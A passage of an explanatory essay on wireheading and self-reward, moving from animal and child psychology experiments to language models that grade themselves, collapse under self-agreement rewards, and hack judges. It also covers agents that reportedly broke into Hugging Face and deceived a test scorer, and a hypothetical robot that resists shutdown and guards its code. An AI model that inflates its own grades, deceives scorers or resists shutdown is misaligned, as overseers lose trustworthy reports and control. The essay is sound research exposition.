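The evidence counts against the premise that nothing else drives the agent. Even the most determined rats slept, and most rats gave up cocaine for something sweet. But a competing motive, like the robot's urge to sort parcels, helps only if it is strong enough at the moment of choice. Routtenberg and Lindy's rats, for example, were presumably hungry throughout the hour in which they failed to eat.

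The premise about fading is true for some electrodes but not others, so the brain is a weaker safeguard than Minsky hoped. An electrode in the right part of the hypothalamus seems to bypass satiation without suppressing anything, and the rat doesn't need to understand its own brain.

None of these experiments gives an animal the full power assumed in the argument. A rat can trigger its reward system but cannot redesign it, and it has to press again every half second. Its behaviour is therefore evidence about the robot that is rewarded only for blinking. No rat has been able to make every act equally rewarding, so the experiments can't show whether an animal with that power would lose all reason to act.

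## Why do people who could reward themselves freely still work?

People already have some control over their own reward. Someone with a report to write can eat the biscuit on their desk first, congratulate themselves on work they haven't started, or daydream about being famous for it. Most people take some of these shortcuts and still write the report. If the hedonic recursion argument applied to people without qualification, they would usually choose the shortcuts over working, because the shortcuts take almost no effort.

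Human reward also works less well when it doesn't depend on performance. In *Social Learning Theory*, the psychologist Albert Bandura describes Lovaas's work with autistic children who did not use speech to communicate. When they got rewards only for copying a therapist's words correctly, they copied accurately. When they got equally generous rewards however badly they copied, their imitation steadily worsened until it barely resembled the therapist's speech. The second arrangement put them in much the same position as the parcel robot that gets a reward of 1 for everything, except that someone else controlled the reward. The puzzle is why people who control their own reward seldom put themselves in that position.

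### Children who paid themselves

In 1967, Bandura and Perloff let children decide how hard they had to work for a reward. Eight full turns of a wheel earned 5 points, and 32 turns earned the maximum of 20. Each child in one group chose the score that would merit a reward. According to *The Reinforcement Effects of Contingent Self-Reward* (Speidel, 1972), a chime rang when the child reached this score, and the child then pressed a button for a token.

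Each child in a second group worked to the same standard as a child in the first, but the experimenters imposed it and the tokens came automatically. Of the three comparison groups, one received tokens in advance with no conditions, one set standards but received no tokens, and one did neither. All the children worked unsupervised, and the experimenters counted how many times each child turned the wheel before wanting to stop.

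No child chose the 5-point standard, which would have earned the most tokens for the least work. About half chose 20 points, which took four times as many turns of the wheel. A third of the children later raised their standard without a matching increase in the tokens they gave themselves. The children who rewarded themselves turned the wheel far more than those in the comparison groups. Girls worked equally hard whether they or the experimenters controlled the tokens. Boys worked hard in both cases, but harder when the experimenters controlled the tokens.

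Speidel found something similar in adults. She gave 45 college students simple addition problems and told them to work for as long as they liked. Some students chose, from three options, how many problems they had to complete before they could show themselves the next part of a film. They completed more problems than students who got only rest breaks, and about as many as students who saw the film automatically on the same schedule. They didn't work significantly faster, so the reward seems to have affected how long they kept going.

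These experiments don't show whether self-imposed standards last. Felixbrod and O'Leary (1973), in *Effects of reinforcement on children's academic behavior*, had children set standards for their own academic work over six sessions. The children did more work than others who received no reward, and the rewards worked as well as when the experimenters imposed the same standards. But with nobody checking on them, the children gradually lowered their standards.

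Adults can influence these standards. According to *Self-control in school children*, telling children to be strict with themselves and praising them for it led them to choose demanding standards and keep them. Demanding standards also produced more work than lenient ones, whether or not the children had chosen them. The drift toward leniency that Felixbrod and O'Leary found would therefore lead children to work less. It is a slow version of what the parcel robot does in one edit, although six sessions are too few to show where it would stop.

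### Why wait for a reward that is already free?

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner had doubts about self-reward as early as 1953. Speidel quotes his example of a man who denies himself company until he has finished a job. Skinner questioned whether this would make the man more likely to do such work in future, and wrote that it "would not be surprising if he were not".

Charles Catania, another behavioural psychologist, took the objection further in a 1975 paper called "The myth of self-reinforcement". If a child can take a token at any time, the token cannot explain why the child turns the wheel first, so something else must be making the child wait. This is very close to the hedonic recursion argument.

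An experiment with pigeons shows one way to produce such waiting. Mahoney and Bandura trained pigeons to peck before eating by taking the food away whenever a bird went to it too early. They then left the food freely available and stopped punishing the birds for eating first. Speidel reports that two pigeons went on pecking before they ate for more than 800 trials. Another had learned to peck nine times for each meal, but one day it stopped pecking and ate freely. Further training restored the habit, though never as firmly as before.

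The food was available to the pigeons all along, so their past explains why they waited. Speidel suggests analysing self-reward as two behaviours, each with its own reward. The child may get a token for turning the wheel, but must be getting something else for waiting until the chime.

Bandura's answer is self-respect. He thinks children feel torn because they want to get the tokens with little effort but would reproach themselves for taking a reward they hadn't earned. He admits this is speculation, since the wheel experiment didn't test it. He thinks children learn these standards from adults who show approval of good work and displeasure at poor work, and from watching how other people reward themselves.

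In another experiment, Bandura and his colleagues had children watch an adult who took a reward only for scores that the children would rarely reach. Some of the children adopted this standard and kept refusing freely available rewards when they were alone. Children were more likely to do this if they had seen someone praise the adult for being strict. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, a warm relationship with the adult made some children more lenient with themselves, perhaps because they took the warmth as permission.

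Bandura therefore accepts that social pressure plays a large part. He writes that most people would give up lofty aspirations if society did not value them, and he sees no reason to think self-reward ever becomes independent of other people. His answer to Catania's question is that people wait because they have learned to care about deserving the reward. Twenty years later, in *Higher-order behavior classes*, Catania (1995) still disagreed, arguing that Bandura's criticisms of behaviourist thinking rested on misunderstandings and neglected how consequences select a person's behaviour over a lifetime.

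Hayes, Rosenfarb and colleagues (1985) found that self-reinforcement worked only when other people knew the person's goals. Letting people reward themselves added nothing. In a second experiment, people with serious study problems improved over a long period just by setting goals, but again only if others knew the goals.

Hayes (1986) found that similar rewards encouraged people to study when someone else delivered them, which suggests that the rewards were not simply too weak to make a difference. This supports Catania, because the same reward seems to lose its effect when people can give it to themselves.

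The wheel experiment suggests the opposite, since children who set standards but got no tokens did less than those who rewarded themselves. However, adults set up the task and provided the tokens, so the children may have expected someone to find out how they behaved. Speidel also describes a study by Bass in which people who had received rewards before reaching a goal later rewarded themselves without waiting for success. People apparently infer from the situation whether they are supposed to earn the reward.

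The premise that only reward drives the agent therefore doesn't hold for the children and students. They want rewards, but they also care what other people think, or what they have learned to think of themselves. That concern seems to weaken when nobody is watching.

### Letting appetite build up

George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who studies self-control, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on having an audience. He thinks people can generate a great deal of reward for themselves, but that it is worth little unless they have an appetite for it. If they take the reward whenever they like, they use up the appetite before it has time to grow. A good way to protect the appetite is to tie the reward to events that are rare or surprising and outside their control.

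A person playing solitaire could declare victory at any time, but it would give them no pleasure. A win is worth having because the player waited for the cards to come out. Daydreams have the same weakness as a declared victory, because the dreamer can skip to the triumphant ending whenever they want.

Suppose someone likes to celebrate, and their appetite for it resets to zero each time. Each celebration gives them pleasure equal to the square of the number of days they waited, up to a maximum of 25 after five days.

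| Days between celebrations | Pleasure each time | Average pleasure per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 7 | 25 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 25 | 2.5 |

Celebrating every five days is best, and celebrating daily wastes most of the possible pleasure. This result depends on appetite building slowly at first. If pleasure grew by 1 for each day of waiting, the average would be 1 a day for any interval of up to 25 days, so there would be no reason to wait.

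Even when waiting pays, people may not manage it. Ainslie cites experiments suggesting that people and animals discount delayed rewards along a hyperbolic curve, which is especially steep for short delays. A common form of this curve gives a reward A that is D days away a present value of

A/(1 + kD)

where k measures impatience. Let k be 1. Just after a celebration, the person values a pleasure of 25 in five days at 25/6, or about 4.2, and a pleasure of 9 in three days at 9/4, or about 2.3. They plan to wait. But on the third day they can have the 9 immediately, while the 25 is still two days away and worth only 25/3, or about 8.3. They celebrate early, and if they do this every time, they average 3 a day instead of 5.

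An outside event can help. If they celebrate only after a weekly choir rehearsal, they average 3.6, which is below the ideal but better than they manage on their own. If the event came at random instead, with a 1 in 5 chance each day, they would average only about 2.8, because some occasions would come too soon and others too late. Any advantage of surprise must therefore come from an effect the table leaves out. People who can see a reward coming may start to enjoy it in advance and spoil their appetite.

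The person also has to resist inventing a new excuse to celebrate. Ribbonfarm's *The Government Within*, an essay about Ainslie's work, explains how a personal rule can help. Breaking a diet once does little harm in itself, but it may destroy the person's confidence that they can keep to the diet at all, so more is at stake in each choice. According to the essay, Ainslie also warns that people may weaken their rules by noticing how arbitrary they are. Like Minsky, he thinks understanding one's own motives too well is risky.

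Ainslie's theory gives a plausible answer to Catania, because people may wait in order to enjoy the reward more. Nobody can directly measure appetite for self-generated reward, so evidence about it is much harder to obtain than evidence for hyperbolic discounting. The theory also explains less about work than it seems to, because an event can be rare and hard to fake without being an achievement. A football result or a lottery draw would do. Finishing a difficult report is a suitable occasion for celebrating, but an agent that only needed to pace its pleasures could do nothing between them.

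The parcel robot would keep waiting even without the outside event. With its daily discount factor of 0.9, it would value a pleasure of 25 two days away at about 20, so on the third day it would refuse the pleasure of 9.

### Why evolution made satisfaction fade

Sterling (2018) argues in *Predictive regulation and human design* that satisfaction fades because its purpose is to help the brain learn. When something turns out better than the brain predicted, certain neurons release a pulse of dopamine, which encourages the animal to repeat what it did. Sterling thinks people experience this pulse as a brief lift in mood. Once the brain has learned to predict the result, the pulse is no longer needed.

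For example, suppose a person's expectation starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new reward. A reward of 10 is 10 better than expected the first time, but only 5 better the second time and 2.5 the third. For every reward to be 10 better than expected, the person would need rewards of 10, 15, 20, 25 and so on. Sterling sees this escalation in modern eating habits, where someone who has had a burger needs a bigger one to be pleasantly surprised again.

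This makes self-reward a poor source of satisfaction, since people usually know what they are about to give themselves. Orseau made a similar point about faking knowledge. Difficult work can keep producing surprises for much longer. Sterling notes that human foragers take about 20 years to produce as much food as they eat, and that their skills keep improving until around age 45. By contrast, someone doing a simple factory job learns it quickly and soon has little left to be pleased about.

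Sterling uses this idea to explain obesity, drug addiction and much else, which is a lot to explain with one mechanism. The link between dopamine and satisfaction is also doubtful, because Berridge has evidence that dopamine affects wanting more than liking. If Berridge is right, a shrinking dopamine signal might explain why people look for something new, but not why they enjoy the old thing less.

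In 2007, the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker proposed an account that does not depend on dopamine. In their model, happiness is an instrument for comparing options, but it has a maximum and a minimum and cannot register very small differences. Evolution would favour an instrument that concentrates its limited range on the outcomes a person is likely to face, so the range should move as the person's prospects change.

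Suppose a forager's happiness works like a gauge with ten marks. If the gauge covers 0 to 10,000 calories, each mark stands for 1,000, so patches that yield 2,200 and 2,600 both register as 2. If it covers only 2,000 to 3,000, they register as 2 and 6, and the forager can tell which patch is better. Later she becomes skilled enough to bring home between 4,000 and 5,000 calories every day. Every day would now register as 10 on the old setting, so the gauge has to move up. After that, a 3,000-calorie day, which once delighted her, registers as 0.

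On this account, fading preserves the differences between rewards, but a high reward soon fades if the agent can get it every day. This limits what people can gain by rewarding themselves for nothing, so no separate safeguard against it had to evolve.

### If an agent could switch the fading off

An agent with full access to itself could remove this limit, and would have good reason to if it cared only about reward. The parcel robot's best plan was worth about 7 when the reward for blinking faded and 10 when it did not, so the robot would remove the fading even if doing so took up to three steps without reward. Some drugs and electrodes already give people and animals a partial version of this choice.

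An agent could lose its reward as a guide even if it never rewarded itself for nothing. Suppose the forager liked the feeling of a good day and fixed her gauge at the beginner's setting. Every day would register as 10, and she would no longer feel any difference between a patch that yields 4,100 calories and one that yields 4,900. She might still choose well out of habit or by counting, but her happiness would no longer help her choose.

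Shame and concern for other people's opinions could still keep such an agent working. The children in the wheel experiment worked for their tokens without the tokens first losing value. But shame is also an internal signal, so an agent that could stop its rewards from fading could probably switch off shame. Other people's opinions are harder to change, though the agent might be able to stop caring about them.

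Whether people would still work depends largely on which pleasures they kept from fading. If a person made self-praise permanently delightful, they would have no need to do anything worth praising. If they only stopped a favourite piece of music from growing stale, they would still have to play it and could still tell it from a bad piece, though they would have less reason to look for new music.

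## Do AI systems that grade themselves stop doing the task?

The children at the wheel could have given themselves tokens for almost no work, but they cared about deserving them, or about what adults would think. A language model may have no such concerns. Yet developers often ask models to judge their own work, because human graders are expensive and, as models improve, fewer people know the right answers. If that judgment is also the reward in training, the model controls its own reward much as the parcel robot does.

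Researchers have let AI systems grade themselves several times since 2025. The models' rewards rose, but their work usually failed to improve or eventually got worse. It is less clear that any of them lost a motive to work, because training can produce the same behaviour in a model that has no motives.

### When the grade is the reward

Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether film reviews were positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The training program made the model's latest output more likely if that round's reward was above its running average, and less likely if it was below.

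In the control condition, the reward was an outside score and the model did not grade its answers. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade did not affect training. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward.

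On summarisation, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, but its summaries scored about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting also measured grade inflation, the model's average grade minus its average outside score.

| Task | Inflation when training ignores the grade | Inflation when the grade is the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | About 0.55 | About 0.92 |
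| Sentiment of reviews | Near zero or negative | About 0.20 |
| Arithmetic | Near zero or negative | Substantial |

Making the grade count clearly increased the inflation of self-grades, but the figures are hard to compare across tasks. The outside score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary. A good summary may use different words and score low, so a model that gives a decent summary 0.75 will look badly overconfident. This could account for much of the 0.55 inflation on summaries.

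The measure also has a ceiling. No grade can exceed 1, so a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can inflate its grades by at most 0.20 on average. Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate their grades more on ambiguous tasks because they expect less reward from honest work. The ceiling could produce the same pattern, since lower accuracy leaves more room for inflation.

Their proof that an agent in this position does best by giving itself full marks uses the same arithmetic as the parcel robot example. If honest work earns at most r per round, where r is less than 1, an agent that works honestly for one round loses at least 1 − r in reward, because it can get the same reward in later rounds either way.

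The proof concerns only the grade. A model that gives itself full marks gets the same reward for an excellent summary as for a terrible one, so the proof doesn't explain why the summaries were so much worse than in the control condition. Part of the reason must be that nothing rewarded the model for writing better summaries. Training may also have made them worse, because it reinforced the summary and the grade together. If a poor summary happened to come before a high grade, poor summaries became more likely too.

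These random changes should stop once the model always gives itself a reward of about 1. The running average keeps nine-tenths of its old value in each round, so if the reward stays at 1, the average closes 90% of the gap to 1 in 22 rounds. After that, the reward hardly changes the model, whether its answers are good or bad. Like the parcel robot that gets a reward of 1 for everything, the model should then keep whatever habits it has.

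Mistral's results on arithmetic fit this explanation. It inflated its grades but still got 75% of the sums right. Perhaps it could already do single-digit sums, and giving itself full marks did not require it to stop. This is more likely than Africa and Ting's suggestion that capable models may treat correct answers and high grades as two sources of reward that add up, because correct answers earned nothing in this condition.

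### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A model can set its own reward without writing down a grade. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each maths problem 32 times. They treated its most common answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that agreed with it. If 20 of the 32 attempts gave the same answer, those 20 got a reward of 1 and the other 12 got 0. This is sensible to try because a model's most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

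Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on its own grades, at first roughly doubled its accuracy on competition problems outside its training set, and its early progress matched that of a model trained with the correct answers. But on the hardest of three problem sets, with about 17,400 problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed as its reward jumped. By step 1,200, it was responding to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1.

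If a model always answers 1, its answers always match each other, so it always gets full reward. Any other fixed answer would work as well. The model could not rewrite the reward rule, but its own answers determined what counted as correct, which gave it the same control over its reward. Answering 1 is very similar to the robot's blinking.

A model trained in this way may still do the calculation correctly and change only its final answer. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model that was asked to simplify a nested fraction and add the numerator and denominator. The model correctly reduced the fraction to 109/33 and added 109 and 33 to get 142, but then gave 0 as its final answer. Its reward during training had depended only on the final answer.

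The shortcut a model learns depends on what the reward measures. He, Zuo and colleagues (*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, 2026) compared a reward for agreement with four rewards for confidence, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters. One confidence reward was the probability the model gave to its whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its parts. If each part has a probability of 0.9, a response with ten parts gets 0.35 and one with a hundred gets about 0.00003. With this reward, the model learned to give very short answers. Two other rewards measured the model's average certainty as it wrote, and the model learned to repeat itself because repeated text is easy to predict.

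Agreement and the remaining confidence measure worked for longer. He and colleagues then combined all the settings that had made training more stable, but the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

They also proved that rewarding agreement strengthens whatever answer the model already prefers. Let p be the probability that an attempt gives the most common answer. If training continued for as long as possible with that answer as the standard, p would rise to

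p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β measures how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. With β = 1, repeating this takes p from 0.6 to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right.

This explains both the early gains and some of the later errors. If the model gets a problem right 60% of the time, training can bring that close to 100%, but if its most common answer is wrong, training makes it more confident in that answer. He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence. Its most common answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases, and in the other 22 it just became more confident.

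### Why every problem gets the same answer

Strengthening existing preferences should leave the model with different answers to different problems, so it doesn't explain why every answer becomes 1. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation that starts from an odd finding by He and colleagues that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently went wrong with 512 or more.

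Ding treats the model's leaning towards an answer as the sum of two parts:

leaning on problem i = (part specific to problem i) + λ × (shared part)

The shared part could be a general bias towards a certain number or format, and λ is how strongly it affects each problem. With N problems, the part specific to each problem gets only 1/N of the training, so adding problems makes the model slower to settle on an answer to any one of them. Every problem trains the shared part, so it can grow just as fast with many problems as with few.

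While the model is still unsure of its answers, a small shared bias decides some close votes, and the rewards from those votes strengthen the bias. Once the model is confident about each problem, the bias fades. The model collapses if the bias comes to dominate its answers before it reaches that confidence.

In the simplest version, each problem has two possible answers and the model makes three attempts. The average push towards the preferred answer is then

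F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is largest, at about 0.096, when p is about 0.79. In Ding's simulations, collapse begins when λ²N × ln(0.096/F) passes about 2.6. The table shows what this threshold implies if λ is 0.1.

| Initial probability of the preferred answer | F | Number of problems at which collapse begins |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.048 | About 370 |
| 70% | 0.084 | About 1,900 |
| 75% | 0.094 | About 10,000 |
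| 79% or more | 0.096 or less | Never |

The theory fits Shafayat and colleagues' results well. Their model collapsed on the hardest problems, where its confidence was presumably lowest, but did not collapse during the experiment when they trained it on only the easiest third of the same set. It also did well when they trained it on just 30 problems. It settled on one answer to each, after which its attempts all agreed and it had nothing more to learn.

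Ding also tested the theory on a small neural network. Removing the shared part prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory ranked individual runs by risk, but its yes-or-no forecasts were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. A bonus for varied answers did not solve the problem. The network stopped favouring one answer overall, but it drifted into another shared pattern unrelated to the task, and its accuracy still suffered.

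Other remedies have worked better. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near peak performance by checking the model against correct answers for 1% of the problems. They also prevented collapse by having the original model choose which answers to reward before training began. The model in training could not change the standard by changing its own answers, and it did about as well as the self-rewarding model at its best.

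Zhang and colleagues used a slowly changing teacher, a running average of the model's past versions that keeps between 99% and 99.99% of its old parameters at each step. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way on hard problems scored 92% on a set of school maths questions, compared with 64% for ordinary self-agreement and 85% for training with correct answers. But on a difficult competition it scored only 14%, compared with 21% for training with correct answers.

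### When a model checks its own work

Agreement is a crude test of quality. A model could instead check whether its own response meets the requirements, which is closer to how a conscientious person works. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere.

Another model first turned each instruction into a checklist. For an instruction to write exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel", the checklist might include the questions "Are there exactly three bullet points?", "Is each about Paris?" and "Does the response avoid the word 'travel'?" Command R7B wrote a response and then answered yes or no to each question. Its reward was based on the share of yes answers, so two out of three would earn partial credit.

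Dash and colleagues measured the model's real performance with IFEval, a test of 541 prompts whose requirements a simple program can check. Its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They call this "always-yes collapse" because the model starts answering yes to almost every question about its work.

They give two reasons for it. First, the model writes and checks with the same parameters, so training can raise the reward either by improving the responses or by making the checks more lenient, and nothing in the reward favours improvement. Second, a model tends to be overconfident about the kind of response it finds easy to write, so it can check other people's work well and still judge its own poorly.

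Once the model approves every response, the responses form the kind of unanimous group that Bay and Yearick analysed, and the learning signal disappears. A missing signal would only stop the model from improving, but this model lost almost 19 percentage points. Most of the harm must have come either from the earlier period, when the checks still distinguished between responses but favoured the wrong ones, or from side effects of making the checker lenient.

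Dash and colleagues then added several safeguards. They trained the model to check responses for which they already had correct labels, and penalised it for marking items "yes" in responses that had failed overall. The score after 100 steps was 74.8% with a strong penalty and 75.6% with a weaker one. Adding recent examples of the model's own work brought the score to 76.3%, and checking each item eight times instead of three brought it to 77.0%.

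| Who checks the responses | IFEval score | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.9% | 0 |
| The model itself, without safeguards | 55.1% | 400 |
| The model itself, with all the safeguards | 77.0% | 100 |
| The original model, unchanged | 73.8% | 200 |
| A separate model with 20 billion parameters | 82.4% | 200 |
| A separate model with 120 billion parameters | 84.0% | 200 |
| A program that applies the real rules | 87.2% | 200 |

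The safeguards helped, but their gain of three points was small compared with the ten or so from a better checker. The runs with safeguards were only a quarter as long as the run that collapsed, so they don't show that the safeguards would prevent a collapse in a longer run. The model also needed the labelled examples, so it was no longer relying only on its own judgment.

When the unchanged original model was the checker, the score stayed almost exactly where it was. The self-checking model started with the same checker, but training could make that one more lenient. So the collapse came from letting the checker change, not just from using a weak one. Keeping the checker fixed did not improve the model, though, because a checker of that quality provided little useful feedback.

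Self-checking may work better when the check is much easier than the task. In a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, finding the right combination can be hard, but checking it takes only a little arithmetic. He and colleagues report preliminary evidence that models can keep improving by verifying their own answers in cases like this.

### Did any of the models choose the easy reward?

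These experiments give a model more control over its reward than any rat has had. Africa and Ting's models could award themselves any grade, any number of times, without penalty, and the reward did not fade. This satisfies the argument's second and fourth premises. The experiments do not test the first and third premises, that the agent chooses by expected reward and that it knows it can set that reward itself.

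The training program did the maximising, and would have done so even if the model hadn't known there was a reward. A model that gives itself full marks in round 300 may do so only because full marks in earlier rounds strengthened the habit, as with the parcel robot's accidental blink. Ding's explanation gives even less reason to suppose that the model made a choice. A slight bias can become dominant because many problems push on it at once, even if no single problem favours the answer 1.

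A collapsed model also keeps answering 1 after training has ended, when there is no reward to get. This looks more like a habit than the pursuit of a goal, although a model that had learned to pursue agreement might behave the same way. The models also didn't become idle. One wrote incoherent text before its stock answer, and another did a whole calculation and then didn't use the result. Both did the task badly, but neither resembled a perfectly satisfied person who sees no point in doing anything.

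A better test would separate the effects of a model's beliefs about its reward from those of habits it learned in training. Researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method by training one copy of a model on documents claiming that its self-grades will determine its reward, and another on documents claiming that nobody will use the grades. If the first copy graded itself more generously, that would be evidence that it was seeking reward. Africa and Ting warn that a capable model might inflate its grades even if they had no effect on training, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it.

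It is also uncertain how far the results apply to larger models. Shafayat and colleagues repeated their experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, which collapsed on the same hard problems, but that model is still small compared with the leading models of 2026. A larger model might be more confident and more often right, which by Ding's theory would delay or prevent the collapse. It might also be better at exploiting the reward in ways that are harder to spot.

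### When someone else does the grading

Larger models can also learn to exploit graders. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes two models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, that predict what a computer will display after a user or program acts on it. During training, a separate model judged the predictions. The team found that a model could learn to raise its score by adding praise to its predictions, such as a remark that an operation had succeeded and every field was correct, without making them more accurate.

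*OPD Before RL* (2026) also reports that, as training went on, a model's responses increasingly included claims that they met the grading criteria, even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. The judge could still give these responses high scores. Many of the scores fell when the researchers had another model regrade the responses, with instructions to ignore such claims and quote the passage that met each criterion. The original judge had often given full marks to every response to a prompt, so a lenient outside judge can destroy the learning signal just as a lenient self-checker can.

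The Qwen Team used several defences. The judge saw only the prediction, not the reasoning behind it. Where a prediction had a single correct form, the judge required an exact match, so praise did not increase the reward. For some of the data, a program checked the result, so praise could not affect that part of the reward.

A model can easily praise its own output, but the judge still sets the reward. The model has to produce something the judge rates highly, and praise earns it nothing if the judge learns to ignore it. This is reward hacking that exploits a bad measure, and the reward continues to guide the model's behaviour.

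Agents that cannot set their own scores may work very hard to cheat. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes days of coordinated effort to deceive the test's scorer. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents' motive was to understand how the scorer worked.

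## Can an agent be designed so that it still has to earn its reward?

The argument for hedonic recursion needs all five of its premises, so a designer only has to make one of them false. Some remedies take away the agent's control over its reward (premise 2). Others attach a drawback to self-given reward (premise 4) or give the agent something other than reward to care about (premise 1).

### Keeping the agent away from its reward

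*A Possible Solution to Hedonic Recursion in Self-Modifying Agents* ends with two proposals, and the first is to make self-modification impossible. The blogger thinks life on Earth partly did this when it switched early on from RNA to the more inert DNA. The comparison is loose, because drugs and electrodes can alter an animal's reward without changing its DNA.

Africa and Ting also think that addressing wireheading requires systems in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them. They contrast this with ordinary reward hacking, where the remedy is to specify the reward better. Even a perfect definition of a well-sorted parcel would not stop a robot from raising the count directly if it could write to the counter.

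A designer can't easily guarantee that an agent will never gain control of its reward, because the designer can only block the routes they know about. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run any code they like by making certain moves in a certain order. Nobody gave players access to the score, but they can use this bug to change it. A player would be unlikely to find the right moves by chance, but could search for them after learning how the console's memory works. Similarly, as an agent learns more about its own hardware, it can use more of its ordinary actions to control its reward.

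Everitt and colleagues therefore don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward to work indefinitely as agents become more capable. In Muehlhauser's interview, Orseau similarly says he thinks hiding an agent's memory from intruders can only delay them.

Separating an agent from the mechanism that rewards it can still help with current systems, as it did when researchers trained models with a grader that the training could not change. But a ban on self-modification also rules out useful changes, such as resolving a conflict between goals.

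### Charging for the shortcut

A designer might hope to make self-given reward harmless by limiting how much of it the agent can get. *Satisfied, Not Solving* tested this idea with its appetite-like reward. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They got extra reward for relieving three needs that grew over time. In some runs, they could press a button that reset all three needs to zero.

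If D is the total level of need, each step's extra reward is the fall in D during that step. Without discounting, the rewards for an episode of T steps add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

D started at 0.75 and could not go below zero, so pressing the button could earn at most 0.75 in total. Reaching the goal quickly was worth almost 1 in addition to any relief, so the best plan was to press the button once or twice and still do the task.

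The agents did not learn this plan. They learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it, and their behaviour with the button stayed close to random. A self-given reward can therefore keep an agent from learning its task even when the incentives favour the task.

A charge of 0.1 per press restored performance, but with a charge of 0.01, the agents succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. This remedy is easy to implement, but the designer has to know which action to charge for, and the agent must not be able to cancel the charge.

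### Does concern for the future help?

The blogger's second proposal relies on death as a natural penalty. An agent that cares strongly about its future should refuse to enjoy itself now if that means having no experiences later. The blogger adds that the agent should seek pleasure rather than avoid pain, presumably because an agent that only avoided pain might welcome death.

Suppose the parcel robot gets a reward of 1 per step for blinking but neglects its maintenance while it blinks, so each step of blinking carries a 5% chance of permanent breakdown. Sorting gives 0.6 per step without that risk. The robot could also spend some time making itself safe, with no reward or risk during that time, and then blink forever.

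| Discount factor | Value of risky blinking | Value of sorting | Longest time it would spend making itself safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 6 | 3 steps |
| 0.99 | 16.8 | 60 | 50 steps |
| 0.999 | 19.6 | 600 | 510 steps |

The proposal works if the robot can't make itself safe. The impatient robot blinks until it breaks down, and the two more patient ones sort parcels. But if the robot can make itself safe, patience makes it willing to work much longer towards a secure life of blinking. A more patient robot would also lose more by being shut down, as the earlier calculation showed, so it would take greater risks to prevent that. The blogger notes that reward-seeking agents strongly defend their own code and considers this an advantage because it helps them survive, but it is a serious drawback for anyone who has to supervise them.

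### Valuing the world instead of the signal

A patient agent, or one that faces penalties, still seeks reward. Hibbard instead proposes an agent that values the state of the world. It infers a model of the world from its past actions and observations, then applies its utility function to the state of the world in that model.

Hibbard illustrates this with his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he is satisfied that they are reasonably happy. A delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were would not serve his wish for them to be well. Similarly, a parcel robot of this kind would score the parcels it believed to be in the right bins, and writing 4,000 into a counter would not change that belief.

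Such an agent can also have a reason not to tamper with its senses. In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. If the agent watches the variable, it can be certain on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875

The agent can replace its observations with anything, but it would then lose track of the variable and average only 0.5, so it leaves them alone. This protection depends on the world being partly unpredictable. In a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned an accurate model could do just as well without observing, so it would have no reason either to preserve its observations or to replace them.

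The main drawback is that the designer has to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests a goal such as keeping John Smith healthy, which requires the agent to find matches in its model for John Smith and his health, and there might be none. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to avoid this, but he supports the approach with two small examples rather than a general proof.

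Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that the state of the world includes the agent's own sensors, so a utility function over states could still give the highest score to a state in which a sensor is stuck at its maximum. Such a function prevents wireheading only if it ignores the condition of the sensors, which is hard to ensure when the agent's model is a neural network that its designers cannot interpret.

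### Treating reward as evidence

In Everitt and Hutter's own proposal, people still give the agent rewards, so nobody has to write the utility function by hand. The agent assumes its rewards reflect a true utility function it does not know. It starts with several hypotheses about this function and uses each reward to judge which is right.

This isn't enough to prevent wireheading. Suppose an agent is playing chess and has two hypotheses about what its designers value.

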